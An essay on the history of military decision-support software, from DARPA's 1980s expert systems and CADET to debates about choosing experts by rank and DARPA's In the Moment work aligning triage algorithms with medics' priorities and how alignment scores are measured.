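FRESH succeeded partly because of the way the Navy and DARPA developed it. They set up a test bed in a room near the fleet's operational headquarters and gave it the same data the headquarters received, but isolated it so that mistakes could not affect real ships. The test bed was running by March 1986, and the first FRESH prototype arrived in June. Experienced officers and technicians tried the prototype under working conditions and told the developers what to change. The Navy also set the requirements itself, whereas for other applications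 DARPA had guessed what the service needed.

Officers could type questions in ordinary English, using a language program that recognised about 5,000 words, including naval terms. Roland and Shiman give the example of an admiral asking how far a battle group can sail at twenty knots on its current fuel. Such a question has a correct answer that the staff can check. FRESH cost about $10 million. It interested the Navy enough that Sherwood's Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *System Input/Output Changes Required to Export the Force Requirements Expert System*, considered its transfer to the Atlantic Fleet.

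### The carrier and the corps

Carnegie Mellon University developed the carrier system, called Combat Action Team, from DARPA's original plan for the Navy. It was meant to assess threats, recommend responses, and write new rules by interviewing expert users. The Navy installed it on the carrier *Carl Vinson* in early 1986, found it useful in exercises that May, and sent an improved version on a six-month tour of the western Pacific. The system could not keep up with events in real time, which severely limited its usefulness as a combat adviser.

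Secrecy hindered the knowledge engineering. Much of what the system needed to know was classified, and the university researchers lacked security clearances, which many did not want. They built each version with invented data and handed it to the Navy, which added the real knowledge. When a version came back to the university for more work, the Navy first removed everything secret, so the researchers had to refine the system without seeing the classified knowledge it used.

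The Army joined later with AirLand Battle Management, which had the most ambitious time target of the headquarters programmes. An army corps, a formation of several divisions, needed three days to prepare a battle plan, and DARPA proposed to cut this to two hours. One expert system would help the corps staff plan the movement of its forces, another would do the same for a division, and a third would plan the corps' artillery fire.

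This project interested the Army from the start, unlike DARPA's driverless vehicle, which the Army had not asked for. The Army agreed in 1985 to share the project's cost and set up groups at Fort Leavenworth, Fort Sill and elsewhere to collect knowledge from its specialists. An early prototype, ANALYST, won enthusiastic reviews from the 9th Infantry Division. By the late 1980s DARPA was handing the whole programme over to the Army and expected to complete the transfer by 1990.

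The two-hour plan did not become normal practice. More than three decades later, Harrell allows about two days for a division's plan alone. Parts of AirLand Battle Management may well have been reused in later software, but the Army did not get the faster planning that had justified the project.

### What critics said in the 1980s

The best-known opponents of Strategic Computing were the Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). The group grew out of an electronic discussion that began in 1981 at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, among people worried about computers and nuclear war. Its members argued that all the programme's research, even on chip design, would end up in machines that killed without human control. They questioned whether any computer in a weapon or any battle management program could recognise friendly troops in its gun sights, or women and children in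 its path. They also thought computers were too unreliable for these tasks. Severo Ornstein, one of the critics, said AI had been "full of false promises and hype".

Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, made his case mainly to Congress. In June 1983 he told it that existing supercomputers were built for numerical calculation, for which the military had little use, and that the new ones would process symbols and finally realise the potential of AI. As Roland and Shiman point out, he was praising the programme for exactly what CPSR feared. At a separate hearing on missile defence, two senators pressed him on whether a president would have time to make an informed decision before weapons in space had to fire. Cooper dismissed the question as hypothetical, and CPSR concluded that he should not be in charge of Strategic Computing either. His replies did not resolve the objection about reliability,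 but CPSR's opposition improved the programme's standing inside the Pentagon.

CPSR had expected the driverless land vehicle, officially meant for reconnaissance, to become a robot tank. Clinton Kelly, who ran the applications, had asked specialists in computer vision what the vehicle could achieve and then, by his own account, "sort of added twenty percent" to their figures. DARPA cancelled the vehicle in the late 1980s, before it became a robot tank. But in 1986 the agency had added a project for "smart weapons" that would find and attack targets far behind enemy lines, which was close to what CPSR had predicted. The headquarters programs, by contrast, remained decision aids.

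The Defense Science Board's report endorsed the applications, but two board members dissented on more practical grounds. Robert Everett, who had helped develop the SAGE air-defence system, thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than it needed computing power. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, feared the programme would waste a generation of young scientists on problems that were not ready to be solved. He wanted more attention to "the do-able". Their dissent appeared in December 1984, when the programme was well under way.

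Doubts were also common among people who built or bought the systems. *Guide to Defense & Aerospace Expert Systems* (Marsh, 1986) collected many of them from trade conferences. Michael Crone and David Hall, who worked for defence contractors, concluded that expert systems could not direct a battle in real time without definite advances in AI. Mike McCown of the Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force laboratory, complained that the systems were brittle. Experts and engineers had to update the knowledge base constantly, which he considered unacceptable in a rapidly changing world. "It hasn't done anything for us yet," an Army general said of artificial intelligence in late 1985.

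The Pacific Fleet partly answered the general within two years. McCown's complaint held up better. Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in late 1987, believed that AI was short of ideas and that more money would not supply them. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon, which no number of oarsmen could do. He cut the annual budget for research on expert systems from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990. Even Feigenbaum, who had defended the idea that experts follow rules, later conceded that the first generation of systems had been narrow, brittle and isolated. Research on speech and written English went better, exceeding several of DARPA's original targets. It gave commanders an easier way to query a program but did not improve the program's answers.

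### CADET and the division of labour

A later planning tool, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET), had more success by leaving the main decision to the commander. It worked out the details of a course of action that a person had already chosen. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes how it did this for a brigade or a division.

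The commander's sketch and statement give CADET between 2 and 20 high-level tasks. In the invented river example, these might be defending the bridge, watching the ford and keeping a reserve. CADET breaks the tasks down a few at a time, using rules about what each kind of task requires. After each round it assigns units, schedules the new tasks, finds routes, and estimates losses and the use of fuel and ammunition, so that the next round can use the results. The finished plan may contain 500 separate actions. CADET took about 20 seconds to produce it on a laptop.

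CADET also plans for enemy reactions. For example, when one unit has to pass through another's positions to attack, a rule checks for enemy guns within range. If there are any, the program assumes they will fire on the passing unit and adds tasks for finding the guns and firing back. It stops after this sequence of action, reaction and counteraction because the developers found further steps too uncertain to be worth planning.

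CADET follows the enemy reaction that its rules suggest and does not compare alternatives. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that a rule may pick a reaction that would leave the enemy badly exposed. An intelligent enemy wouldn't choose that reaction, so a large part of the plan would be wrong.

CADET's developers also let officers decide what to do when a plan broke a limit. Many planning programs go back and try again when a unit would arrive late or run short of supplies, but CADET finishes the plan and highlights the problem. Its developers had noticed that officers often knew a way around the problem or were willing to accept the risk to reach the objective. Sometimes the problem meant that the commander's original idea needed changing, which was outside the program's job.

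Before the evaluation, some experienced planners said that tactical planning was more art than science and dismissed attempts to automate it. Others thought automation would mostly help beginners, or worried that an enemy could predict a computer's plans. The developers responded with a blind test similar to the one Alan Turing proposed for comparing a machine with a person.

CADET's developers took five brigade attacks from earlier US Army exercises, along with the planning tables that human staffs had written by hand. CADET produced tables for the same five courses of action, and a retired Army officer checked them, changing or deleting no more than 2 to 3% of the entries. The developers then prepared each plan in two styles, tidying the human tables to look like a computer's work and adding spelling mistakes and inconsistent terms to CADET's. Nine judges, all majors, lieutenant colonels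 or colonels in the Army or Marines, gave each product three grades.

Each CADET plan took about 0.4 person-hours, almost all of it for the retired officer's review, compared with roughly 16 for the human staffs. The developers concluded that the plans were of comparable quality. This comparison produced the clearest result of any of these programmes, because the judges did not know which plans came from a machine.

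The forty-fold saving is approximate. No one had recorded how long the original staffs worked, so people who had taken part in or observed similar exercises estimated the 16 hours. CADET's figure left out the time to enter the commander's sketch, on the assumption that a future headquarters would send it in digital form. Even if entering it took an hour, the saving would be large.

The judges graded the plans on paper, with no enemy to exploit them, so the grades did not settle the worry about predictability. The human staffs and CADET also started from the same human course of action. The test therefore compared how well they filled in a commander's idea, and it could not show whether a machine would have produced a good one. Kott and colleagues say that CADET could not generate a sophisticated strategy and relied on the user for it. They hoped it would give commanders more time to work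 on strategy.

The Army's Battle Command Battle Laboratory tried CADET as part of a larger system that also let officers enter their sketches. Rasch, Kott and Forbus (2002), in *AI on the Battlefield*, reported that the experiment showed potential for dramatic time savings and dispelled concerns that such tools would harm the creative side of command. Kott had helped build CADET, so this assessment came partly from a developer. In the blind test, officers had struggled to read CADET's planning tables, although the format was the Army's own. The developers suspected that such tables work well as shorthand for one's own thinking but much less well for explaining someone else's.

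### Deep Green

In the late 2000s DARPA returned to the decisions a commander makes during battle. Its Deep Green programme, whose name alluded to the chess computer Deep Blue, was meant to help the commander think ahead. The commander would draw options on a digital map and explain them aloud, and software would turn the drawings into plans. A simulator called Blitzkrieg would run these plans against possible enemy plans to produce a range of futures. Another component, Crystal Ball, would compare the futures with incoming reports, estimate which were becoming more likely and warn the commander when to prepare new options.

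People would still supply the options, as they did for CADET. The forecast was new, and it was also the hardest part to get right. Deep Blue could calculate ahead because the rules of chess fix exactly what each move does, but a battle simulator has to estimate what a bombardment will do to a tired battalion, and it can only explore enemy plans that somebody has thought to include. The Army never adopted the complete system. The sketching tool lasted longest, and its developers continued it as Sketch-Thru-Plan.

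## Whether promotion finds the judgement worth copying

Before a knowledge engineer can interview an expert, somebody has to choose one, and developers of military programs have usually relied on rank. The judges in CADET's blind test, for example, were all majors or above. This practice depends on the officer-selection assumption, the premise that promotion picks out the people with the best battlefield judgement. As an argument, it runs:

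1. Some officers have much better battlefield judgement than others.
2. Promotion selects for that judgement.
3. Senior commanders are therefore the experts whose judgement a program should encode.

The view that promotion finds the judgement worth copying is inferred here from how developers chose their experts. Ainslie (1996), in *Visualization of the Battlefield*, a contractor's report for the US Army, comes close to stating it with "We generally know who the experts are", but then describes experts by what they notice and foresee, without mentioning rank. Tucker (2019), in *Dereliction of Operational Expertise*, a monograph by an Army major, comes closer. It describes a fictional colonel who failed in battle and died, after the Army had assumed from his illustrious résumé that he could make sound decisions.

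Chess players have ratings based on wins and losses, but most other fields have no such measure, so researchers usually identify experts by asking their peers, according to Kahneman and Klein in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Firefighters, for example, might say that a fire would not have spread so far if another captain had been in charge. Promotion is a formal version of this recognition, but superiors make the judgement instead of peers. They consider much besides tactics, and in peacetime they have no battles to judge by.

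### Rank and the quality of plans

If promotion selected strongly for battlefield judgement, higher-ranking officers should make better plans. *Overview of Army Tactical Planning Performance Research* (Fallesen, 1993) reviewed about twenty years of studies for the US Army's behavioural research institute. Few studies looked at officers' individual characteristics, which didn't surprise Fallesen, because armed forces often treat the qualities of their personnel as a sensitive subject.

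In one study, Michel and Riedel gave the same tactical problems to instructors, who were lieutenant colonels, and to students, who were majors. Each officer analysed the information and drew up a concept for a division's attack or defence. The two groups used the information in different patterns, but their concepts were equally good. The comparison covers only one step in rank, but the lieutenant colonels' teaching role should have given them an extra advantage.

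Another study, by Andriole and colleagues, had three colonels plan a corps operation together and then three lieutenant colonels do the same. The colonels were more cautious and deliberate, kept closer to doctrine and felt surer of the enemy's intentions, yet had less confidence in their own solution. The lieutenant colonels looked less for ways their plan could go wrong. Fallesen points out that the researchers published no figures. The study also had only one group at each rank, so one unusually cautious colonel could account for the whole difference.

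Comparisons between officers and college students involve a much larger gap in experience, and the results are mixed. Badre showed both groups maps with symbols for military units and then tested their memory of each unit's type, side and position. The officers did no better, even when the units stood in a structured pattern, whereas chess experts and novices differ in how they handle patterns of pieces. Fallesen argues that anyone can sort military symbols, so the task did not require an officer's knowledge. In a study by Hamm, officers and students roughly agreed on which facts mattered in a problem about a helicopter crash, but the students gave a higher probability of success. This fits the idea that officers learn to think about what might go wrong.

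The same habit appears in the study most favourable to the first premise. MacMillan, Entin and Serfaty had three "super experts" rate 26 officers on tactical planning tasks, while two observers with no background in the subject recorded what the officers did. Higher-rated officers produced more detailed courses of action and went straight to the critical unknowns. They better understood how events would follow one another, worried more about risks, identified more potential problems, anticipated changes and planned for contingencies. Officers evidently differ in ways that even an outsider can see. Andriole's colonels also searched harder for flaws than the lieutenant colonels did, so rank may have some connection with good planning.

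Fallesen calls the results for the 26 officers preliminary. With so few people, a correlation has to reach about 0.39 to pass the usual significance test, and one is more likely to pass by luck as observers record more kinds of behaviour. The measure of skill was also the opinion of three people. If those three admired caution and detail, officers who showed both would have scored well whether or not their plans would have beaten an enemy.

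Exercises come closer to measuring results. One Army method scores a plan by the share of its elements, such as missions and boundaries, that stay in force for as long as the planners intended. Six divisions averaged 72%, with scores ranging from 40% to 98%. A good plan can still score low if the opposing side fights well. Carter, Lockhart and Patton found that staffs rated more competent did better in simulated battles, but they found no significant link between staff processes and the outcome. These figures describe whole headquarters, so they don't measure a commander's judgement separately from the work of the staff.

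### What promotion rewards

People who choose future commanders can feel sure of their choices and still be wrong. In 1955 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, using field tests and an interview. He felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could predict how they would do in training and eventually in combat. When the officer school sent back its statistics, he learned that the assessments had almost no predictive value. He called this misplaced confidence the "illusion of validity".

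A promotion board has more evidence, since it reads years of evaluation reports by an officer's superiors. *Tacit Knowledge in Military Leadership* (Hedlund, Horvath and colleagues, 1998) gives some reason to think that superiors recognise good judgement. The researchers tested 562 officers from 44 US battalions at the platoon, company and battalion levels of command. Each question described a real situation an officer had faced and offered possible responses. The researchers then compared the scores with ratings of each officer's effectiveness as a leader.

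At all three levels, officers who did well on the test received better ratings from their superiors. The test predicted effectiveness ratings better than verbal reasoning, experience or a similar test for business managers did. Among company commanders it also predicted the ratings of peers and subordinates. Promotion based on superiors' reports is therefore likely to favour officers who have learned from their work, and length of service alone would be a poorer guide.

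But the researchers deliberately left out tactical and technical knowledge. They asked about influencing people, such as how to handle a difficult senior officer. An officer might be excellent at that and still put the reserve behind the wrong crossing. They also used samples of experts to score the answers, so a high score partly reflects agreement with people the Army already considered good leaders.

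Spain, Mohundro and Banks (2015), in *Intellectual Capital*, describe a study of 13 years of West Point graduates. Contrary to the study's hypothesis, officers who were one standard deviation higher in cognitive ability had 29% lower odds of early promotion to major, 18% lower odds of early promotion to lieutenant colonel and 32% lower odds of selection for battalion command. If an officer of average ability had an even chance of commanding a battalion, an otherwise similar officer one standard deviation higher would have a chance of about 40%.

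The study controlled for months deployed, branch, gender, ethnicity and other differences, including academy grades. The boards had no direct information about anyone's cognitive ability, so something correlated with it must have affected their decisions. By contrast, cadets' military grades, which came mainly from 11 ratings of how they did their jobs at the academy, strongly predicted both early promotion and command. This supports part of the officer-selection assumption, because it shows that promotion is far from random and rewards a quality that appears early and lasts.

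Spain and colleagues offer four explanations. Able officers may spend more time at universities and so collect fewer evaluation reports and less tactical experience. Some of the senior officers who rate them may distrust intellect or mistake questions for disloyalty. Able officers may sense that the Army doesn't value ideas and lose motivation. Or they may be worse junior officers. The commander of a special operations selection team told the researchers that his unit avoided candidates with high IQ scores because "they take too long to make a decision".

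Diligence may be a fifth explanation. The study held academic grades constant, so it compared cadets with similar grades but different ability. The abler cadets probably worked less hard for those grades, and may go on to work less hard in the Army. The same pattern appeared separately among cadets with low, medium and high military grades, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a cadet can work hard at drill and neglect mathematics.

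Cognitive ability is also different from battlefield judgement. Hedlund and colleagues cite research by Fred Fiedler, who found that more intelligent leaders tended to do better under low stress but worse under high stress, when experience mattered more. Passing over the cleverest officers for promotion might therefore do little harm in battle. But in an experiment described in Fallesen's review, pairs of officers compared two courses of action and justified their choice, and three of the nine mental tests correlated with how well officers understood the situation or defended their decision. Ability seems to help with planning at a desk, the part of command that most of the headquarters programs were meant to support.

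Promotion is also cumulative. An officer becomes a general only after doing well as a lieutenant, captain and major, in jobs that reward energy and compliance more than strategy. Spain and colleagues argue that by the time the Army wants senior officers who think well, it may already have passed over many of them. The rules in a program meant to advise a corps commander would then come from people whom the Army first chose for running a company well.

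### How much promotion could achieve

None of these studies gives a figure for how closely promotion follows battlefield judgement, but a simple model shows what illustrative correlations of 0.3 and 0.6 would imply. Suppose boards score every officer and promote the top 10%. If the scores follow a bell curve, the promoted officers' scores average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores correlate 0.3 with judgement, the promoted officers' judgement averages 0.3 × 1.755 = 0.53 standard deviations above the mean, which is about the 70th percentile of all officers. If the correlation is 0.6, the average is 1.05 standard deviations above the mean, about the 85th percentile.

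| Correlation between score and judgement | Average judgement of promoted officers | Percentile of that average | Promoted officers with below-average judgement | Share of the best tenth in judgement who are promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50th | 50% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 70th | 29% | 22% |
| 0.6 | 1.05 | 85th | 10% | 39% |

A better average helps an army with thousands of commanders, but a knowledge engineer usually works with one expert or a handful, so the variation between individual officers matters more. At a correlation of 0.3, an engineer who picks a promoted officer at random has nearly a three-in-ten chance of encoding judgement worse than the average officer's. Even at 0.6, the boards pass over most of the officers with the best judgement.

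Stricter selection helps less than one might expect. If the boards promoted only the top 1%, the average score would rise to 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, but with a correlation of 0.3 between score and judgement, the officers' judgement would average only 0.80 above it, about the 79th percentile. Promoting the top 10% at a correlation of 0.6 would yield better judgement on average. A general has passed many boards, but if they all read the same kind of report, later boards repeat the earlier ones' mistakes as well as their good choices.

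However, the model treats judgement as fixed. Promotion gives officers command of larger forces, and they may learn from it. A colonel who was no better than his fellow captains fifteen years ago could be far better than they are now if the work taught him something about battle.

### Whether war teaches judgement

Klein had spent much of his career studying the successes of experienced people, and Kahneman much of his studying the errors of confident ones. They worked together for several years to find out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly agreed. In their view, people develop intuition worth trusting only when their surroundings are regular enough for visible signs to be a good guide to what will happen, and when they have had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

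Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them can tell that a baby has a dangerous infection before the blood test shows it, because such infections produce early signs and the nurses soon find out whether they were right. People who pick stocks can be just as confident, but they don't meet the first condition, because the price already reflects any public sign that a share will rise. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend looking at the conditions in which an expert learned instead of trusting the expert's confidence.

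"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" mentions warfare in passing, alongside poker, as uncertain but regular. The best move doesn't always win, but it reliably improves the odds. This is plausible for much of what a commander must judge. At the invented river, the time a tired battalion needs to move six kilometres, or the effect of a dry month on the ford, will be much the same from one battle to the next. The enemy's intentions are harder to judge, because an enemy who knows what signs the defender looks for has a reason to fake them.

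A commander may therefore be an expert on some questions and not on others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule in most professions. Their example is auditors, who judge hard figures such as unpaid bills well but may be much worse at spotting fraud. If commanders are similar, a colonel's rules about movement and terrain would be worth encoding, but his rules about deception would need separate evidence.

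The second condition is harder for armies to meet. A poker player sees the result of a hand within minutes and plays thousands of them, while an officer can serve for thirty years without commanding in a major battle. In a large war, a commander whose division fights for a year makes many decisions to learn from, and superiors have some results to judge the commander by. But the feedback is slow and confusing. The commander may never find out what the enemy intended, and cannot test whether the other option would have worked better.

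People can even learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. Something similar could happen to a commander who suspects that a village supports the enemy and shells it. If the villagers respond by shooting at the commander's troops, the suspicion will seem correct.

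Exercises can supply some of what war doesn't. They can be frequent, they have a live opponent, and umpires can show both sides what happened. Kahneman and Klein note that fire commanders, too, learned from a mixture of real and virtual experience. But Ainslie concluded that the Army had to prepare for so many kinds of mission that commanders couldn't practically gain the experience they would need. He called for research on training that could replace that experience. In *The Human Dimensions of Battle Command*, a paper from the Army's research institute, Halpin (1996) found that the Army had done little to teach people how to think in situations that procedure didn't cover.

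In the exercises Fallesen reviewed, officers often practised doing their job badly. In a 1992 summary of the Army's training programme for division and corps headquarters, 64% of the units had unsatisfactory plans. At lower levels, intelligence officers rarely played the enemy when their staffs war-gamed a plan, so the staffs did not get to practise against someone trying to outwit them. More than twenty-five years later, Tucker reported a widespread belief in the Army that leaders still got too little practice making decisions in training. He also suspected that their feedback was not frank enough.

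Tucker recounts that in 1995 the Marine general Paul Van Riper matched Marine generals against Wall Street traders in a simulated stock market and a wargame, and the traders won both. Van Riper thought the traders were "far more willing to act decisively" on incomplete and contradictory information. Two contests on one occasion are only an anecdote, and the traders may have been lucky or more used to fast games. The story also fits poorly with Kahneman and Klein's analysis, which uses predicting share prices as one of its main examples of a task at which people become confident without becoming skilled. If boldness won the wargame, the result may reflect the game's design more than the generals' judgement.

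### Choosing experts by performance

Armed forces have good reasons to promote people for qualities other than tactical judgement. A brigade commander has to keep several thousand people disciplined and supplied, persuade tired subordinates to carry out a dangerous order, and answer for the dead. Someone with brilliant tactical judgement who can't do these things shouldn't command a brigade. The ratings that Hedlund and colleagues collected suggest that superiors notice leadership, and promoting officers for it is probably sensible.

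This defence justifies promotion, but not its use in choosing the experts a program will copy. The program needs only their judgement, because it will not lead anyone or answer for the result. A brilliant tactician whom nobody would follow is therefore a better source than an excellent commander with middling judgement.

Some qualities that help people gain recognition may mislead developers as well. Ainslie reproduces the psychologist James Shanteau's list of fourteen characteristics of experts, which includes open confidence in one's own decisions and the ability to convince others of one's expertise. Both are common among real experts, but they also help people who only seem expert. Another item on the list is that experts often can't explain how they decide. A developer looking for a fluent, self-assured officer to interview could therefore pass over the better judge.

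Rank still has some practical value. A captain has never had to plan for a corps and may not know what its artillery can do or how long its orders take to reach the troops. Senior officers may also be more willing to use a program if they respect the officer whose judgement it copies. Developers could reasonably use rank to list candidates, as long as they then test each one.

According to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, expertise leads to superior performance that the expert can reproduce. To apply this standard to the river problem, developers might recruit forty officers, from captains to colonels, and have each defend the river in a series of simulated battles against people trying to win. Every officer would face the same mixture of bluffs, dry fords and late reinforcements, and the developers would record the results before looking at anyone's rank.

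Performance is required to be reproducible in order to exclude luck. Suppose all forty officers are equally good and each has an even chance of winning any battle. The chance that a particular officer wins six out of six is 1 in 64, but the chance that at least one of the forty does so is about 47%. A developer who relied on those six battles alone could easily encode the habits of a lucky officer. The officers with the best records should therefore play a second set of battles, and only those who win again should count as experts. Reputations from real wars can rarely be checked this way, since few generals fight enough comparable battles.

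Developers could do better than promotion by testing even a few officers. If a test correlates 0.6 with judgement, and they take the top scorer among ten officers chosen at random, that officer's judgement will average 1.54 × 0.6 = 0.92 standard deviations above the mean, or about the 82nd percentile. In the earlier model, where promotion correlated 0.3 with judgement, promoted officers reached the 70th. These figures are again illustrative, and the advantage disappears if the test predicts judgement no better than promotion does.

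Parts of such a test already exist. The study of the 26 officers showed that observers without military experience can record the behaviour that goes with high ratings, which makes testing cheaper. *Small Unit Decision Making (SUDM) Assessment Battery Final Report* (Ross, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) describes a set of tests for decision-making in small units, prepared for the US Office of Naval Research. CADET's developers had already shown how to hide a plan's origin from its graders. Doing the same here would keep judges from grading a plan higher because a colonel wrote it.

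In some fields, developers can fit a formula directly to outcomes without an expert. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human judgement with formulas or other mechanical methods. The mechanical methods did better in 63, people did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. But a formula needs a reliable measure of success, many similar cases, and conditions that will not soon change. Loan officers' work meets these requirements because borrowers either repay or default. Real battles are few, differ greatly from one another, and change with each new weapon.

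Testing has a similar weakness, because the outcome of a simulated battle depends on its designers' assumptions. If the simulator makes artillery too deadly, the officers who rely on artillery will win both rounds and the developers will encode their preference. The players also know that nobody will die, which matters if Fiedler is right that stress changes who leads well. Developers can reduce the first problem by using several simulators with different assumptions and by having experienced officers look for victories that depended on a quirk of the software. They can do less about the absence of fear, but it matters less for a program that helps a staff plan two days ahead than for one that advises during the fighting.

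## Copying decision makers with trained models

Developers who train a model can skip much of the interview, because they need examples of an expert's decisions rather than the expert's rules. Tacit knowledge is therefore less of an obstacle, but the developers still have to decide what the program should have in common with the expert.

A trained model could imitate one person. In the invented river example, a model of the retired colonel would send the reserve where he would have sent it, even if that was the wrong crossing. *Capturing A Commander's Decision Making Style* (2017) describes one such attempt, a cognitive model of how a naval commander weighs options, which the researchers evaluated in an online naval warfare game.

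A model could also match only the colonel's priorities, such as how many casualties he would risk to hold the bridge for another day, and rely on other knowledge for everything else. Or the developers could leave the colonel out and aim for plans that succeed, regardless of who would choose them. These approaches lead to different results when the colonel makes a mistake, such as misreading a feint. A model that imitates him makes the same mistake. A model that shares only his priorities might recognize the feint and still accept the losses he would accept. A model built to produce successful plans might differ from him on both the feint and the acceptable losses.

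### Triage without an agreed answer

DARPA's In the Moment programme tries to build algorithms whose priorities match those of human experts. It began with battlefield triage, the sorting of wounded people by who gets treated first. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) explains that developers usually test AI against an answer key, which requires people to agree on the answers, but trusted professionals disagree about difficult triage cases.

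Matt Turek, the first manager of DARPA's In the Moment programme, borrowed a solution from medical imaging. Radiologists outline the same organ slightly differently, so researchers check whether a program's outline falls within the range of theirs. In the Moment would likewise collect decisions from trusted people and see where an algorithm's decisions fell among them. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (2024), Turek defined trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to the algorithm.

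Medics may lack an agreed answer because they disagree about the facts or because they value different things. One medic may pass over a casualty because she thinks he will die anyway, and another may treat him because he is a comrade. Better information about his chances could change the first medic's mind but not the second's. Matching a model to a decision maker's priorities makes sense when the disagreement is about values, but when it is about facts, one of the medics may be wrong.

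According to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology would measure people's attributes, while Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research built the algorithms and CACI ran the evaluation. A University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses would advise on law, ethics and policy.

### Measuring a medic's priorities

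The programme calls the traits it measures "key decision-maker attributes". *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) gives an early list, drawn from previous research and interviews with triage experts. Knowledge engineers had also interviewed experts, but they were looking for an expert's rules rather than for differences between experts.

*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes how to measure the attributes of human decision makers. Participants take psychometric tests of traits such as risk aversion, then work through short triage problems called probes. One probe shows two casualties and offers five courses of action. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible tends to favour patients likely to survive, while someone who cares less about the total tends to go to the most critical patient.

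An accurate profile would take 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario. The researchers used far fewer and turned the answers into a smooth probability curve, using a method that in effect places a small hump at each answer and adds the humps together. They first described each person with a single number, but alignment scores bunched between about 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for decisions written to match the person ideally.

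The curve also preserves a person's inconsistency. That is useful if a medic varies her choices for good reasons, such as turning to the most critical patients once she has saved enough of the others. But the curve also records variation caused by tiredness or a misread chart as part of her style.

Some evidence suggests that the probes capture more than how people answer them. McVay, de Visser and colleagues report in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* that the attribute scores predicted how people behaved in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated patients and whom they evacuated.

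### Steering a model towards a target

The simplest way to give a language model a person's priorities is to describe them in the prompt. *ALIGN* (2025) shows a model choosing which of two patients to treat first, a thief or a person who tried to stop the thief. The prompt told the model to put high weight on what patients morally deserve, and it chose the person who tried to stop the thief, citing that person's greater "moral merit".

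Prompts of this kind work for "high" and "low" but are poor at settings in between, and the model's own biases can come through. Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, therefore took the choice away from the language model. The Kitware team's method has three steps:

1. The language model receives the definition of an attribute, some scored examples and the new case.
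2. It predicts, from 0 to 100, how strongly each possible choice expresses the attribute.
3. Ordinary arithmetic selects the choice whose score is closest to the target.

In the team's example, the rules of engagement require an army medic to treat Americans and others neutrally. Patient A, a soldier from the medic's own unit, has substantial internal injuries. Patient B, an enemy, has a severe puncture wound in the thigh. A baseline model without a target follows the rules of engagement and chooses to treat Patient B. The aligned system has a target of 90 for "ingroup bias", the tendency to favour one's own unit. Its language model scores treating Patient A at 100 and treating Patient B at 0. The score for Patient A is closer to the target, so the system chooses to treat Patient A.

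The method makes it easy to change whom the system matches. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) points out that the scores need to be computed only once and can then be used for any target. Matching a new medic takes a new set of numbers, whereas an expert system would have needed new rules for a new expert.

Cohn and colleagues also tested a system like Parallax's, which retrieves earlier triage decisions that resemble the new case in both the patient's condition and the decision maker's profile, then adapts them. RAND's war games used stored cases in a simpler way. Turek warned in 2023 that approaches relying mainly on training data can be "notoriously brittle". Kitware's method needs only a few labelled triage examples, but the language model that scores the choices was trained on a huge body of text, so the method doesn't fully avoid this problem.

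### How the alignment score works

Adams and colleagues computed alignment as 1 minus the gap between the target and the average attribute value of the system's choices. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, a system with a target of 0.9 whose choices average 0.8 has an alignment score of 0.9. The aligned system scored 31% higher than the baseline on average.

However, a model scored on its average choice can get a perfect score without ever choosing as the person it copies would. Suppose a medic strongly favours her own unit in half of all cases and not at all in the other half. A model that always favours her unit moderately has the same average.

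Cohn and colleagues compare whole distributions instead, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P is the medic's distribution, Q the machine's and M the average of the two, the divergence is

½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where each sum runs over the possible attribute values. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap, so a lower divergence means better alignment. Three invented models show how the two measures differ:

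| Decision maker | Attribute values of its choices | Score from the average | Divergence from the medic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medic | 1 in half the cases, 0 in the other half | – | – |
| Model A | Always 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Model B | 1 in 60% of cases, 0 in 40% | 0.9 | 0.007 |
| Model C | 1 wherever the medic chose 0, and 0 wherever she chose 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

The divergence correctly ranks Model B far above Model A. But Model C matches the medic perfectly on both measures even though it disagrees with her about every patient, because a distribution doesn't show which case led to which choice. A good score therefore means that two decision makers express an attribute about equally often and equally strongly, but they may still choose to treat different patients.

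### Whom medics would delegate to

In the programme's main test, researchers measure a medic's attributes, then show the medic the decisions of several anonymous decision makers, some of them algorithms aligned with the medic and some not. The medic rates how trustworthy each one is and says whether to delegate to it, without knowing which are machines.

In an early study of 32 military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics, Cohn and colleagues tested two attributes, the weight people put on saving the most lives and the weight they put on patients' later quality of life. They found no significant link between alignment and trust for either one. They concluded that about twelve probes per attribute were too few and that participants often lacked the information to apply their own priorities.

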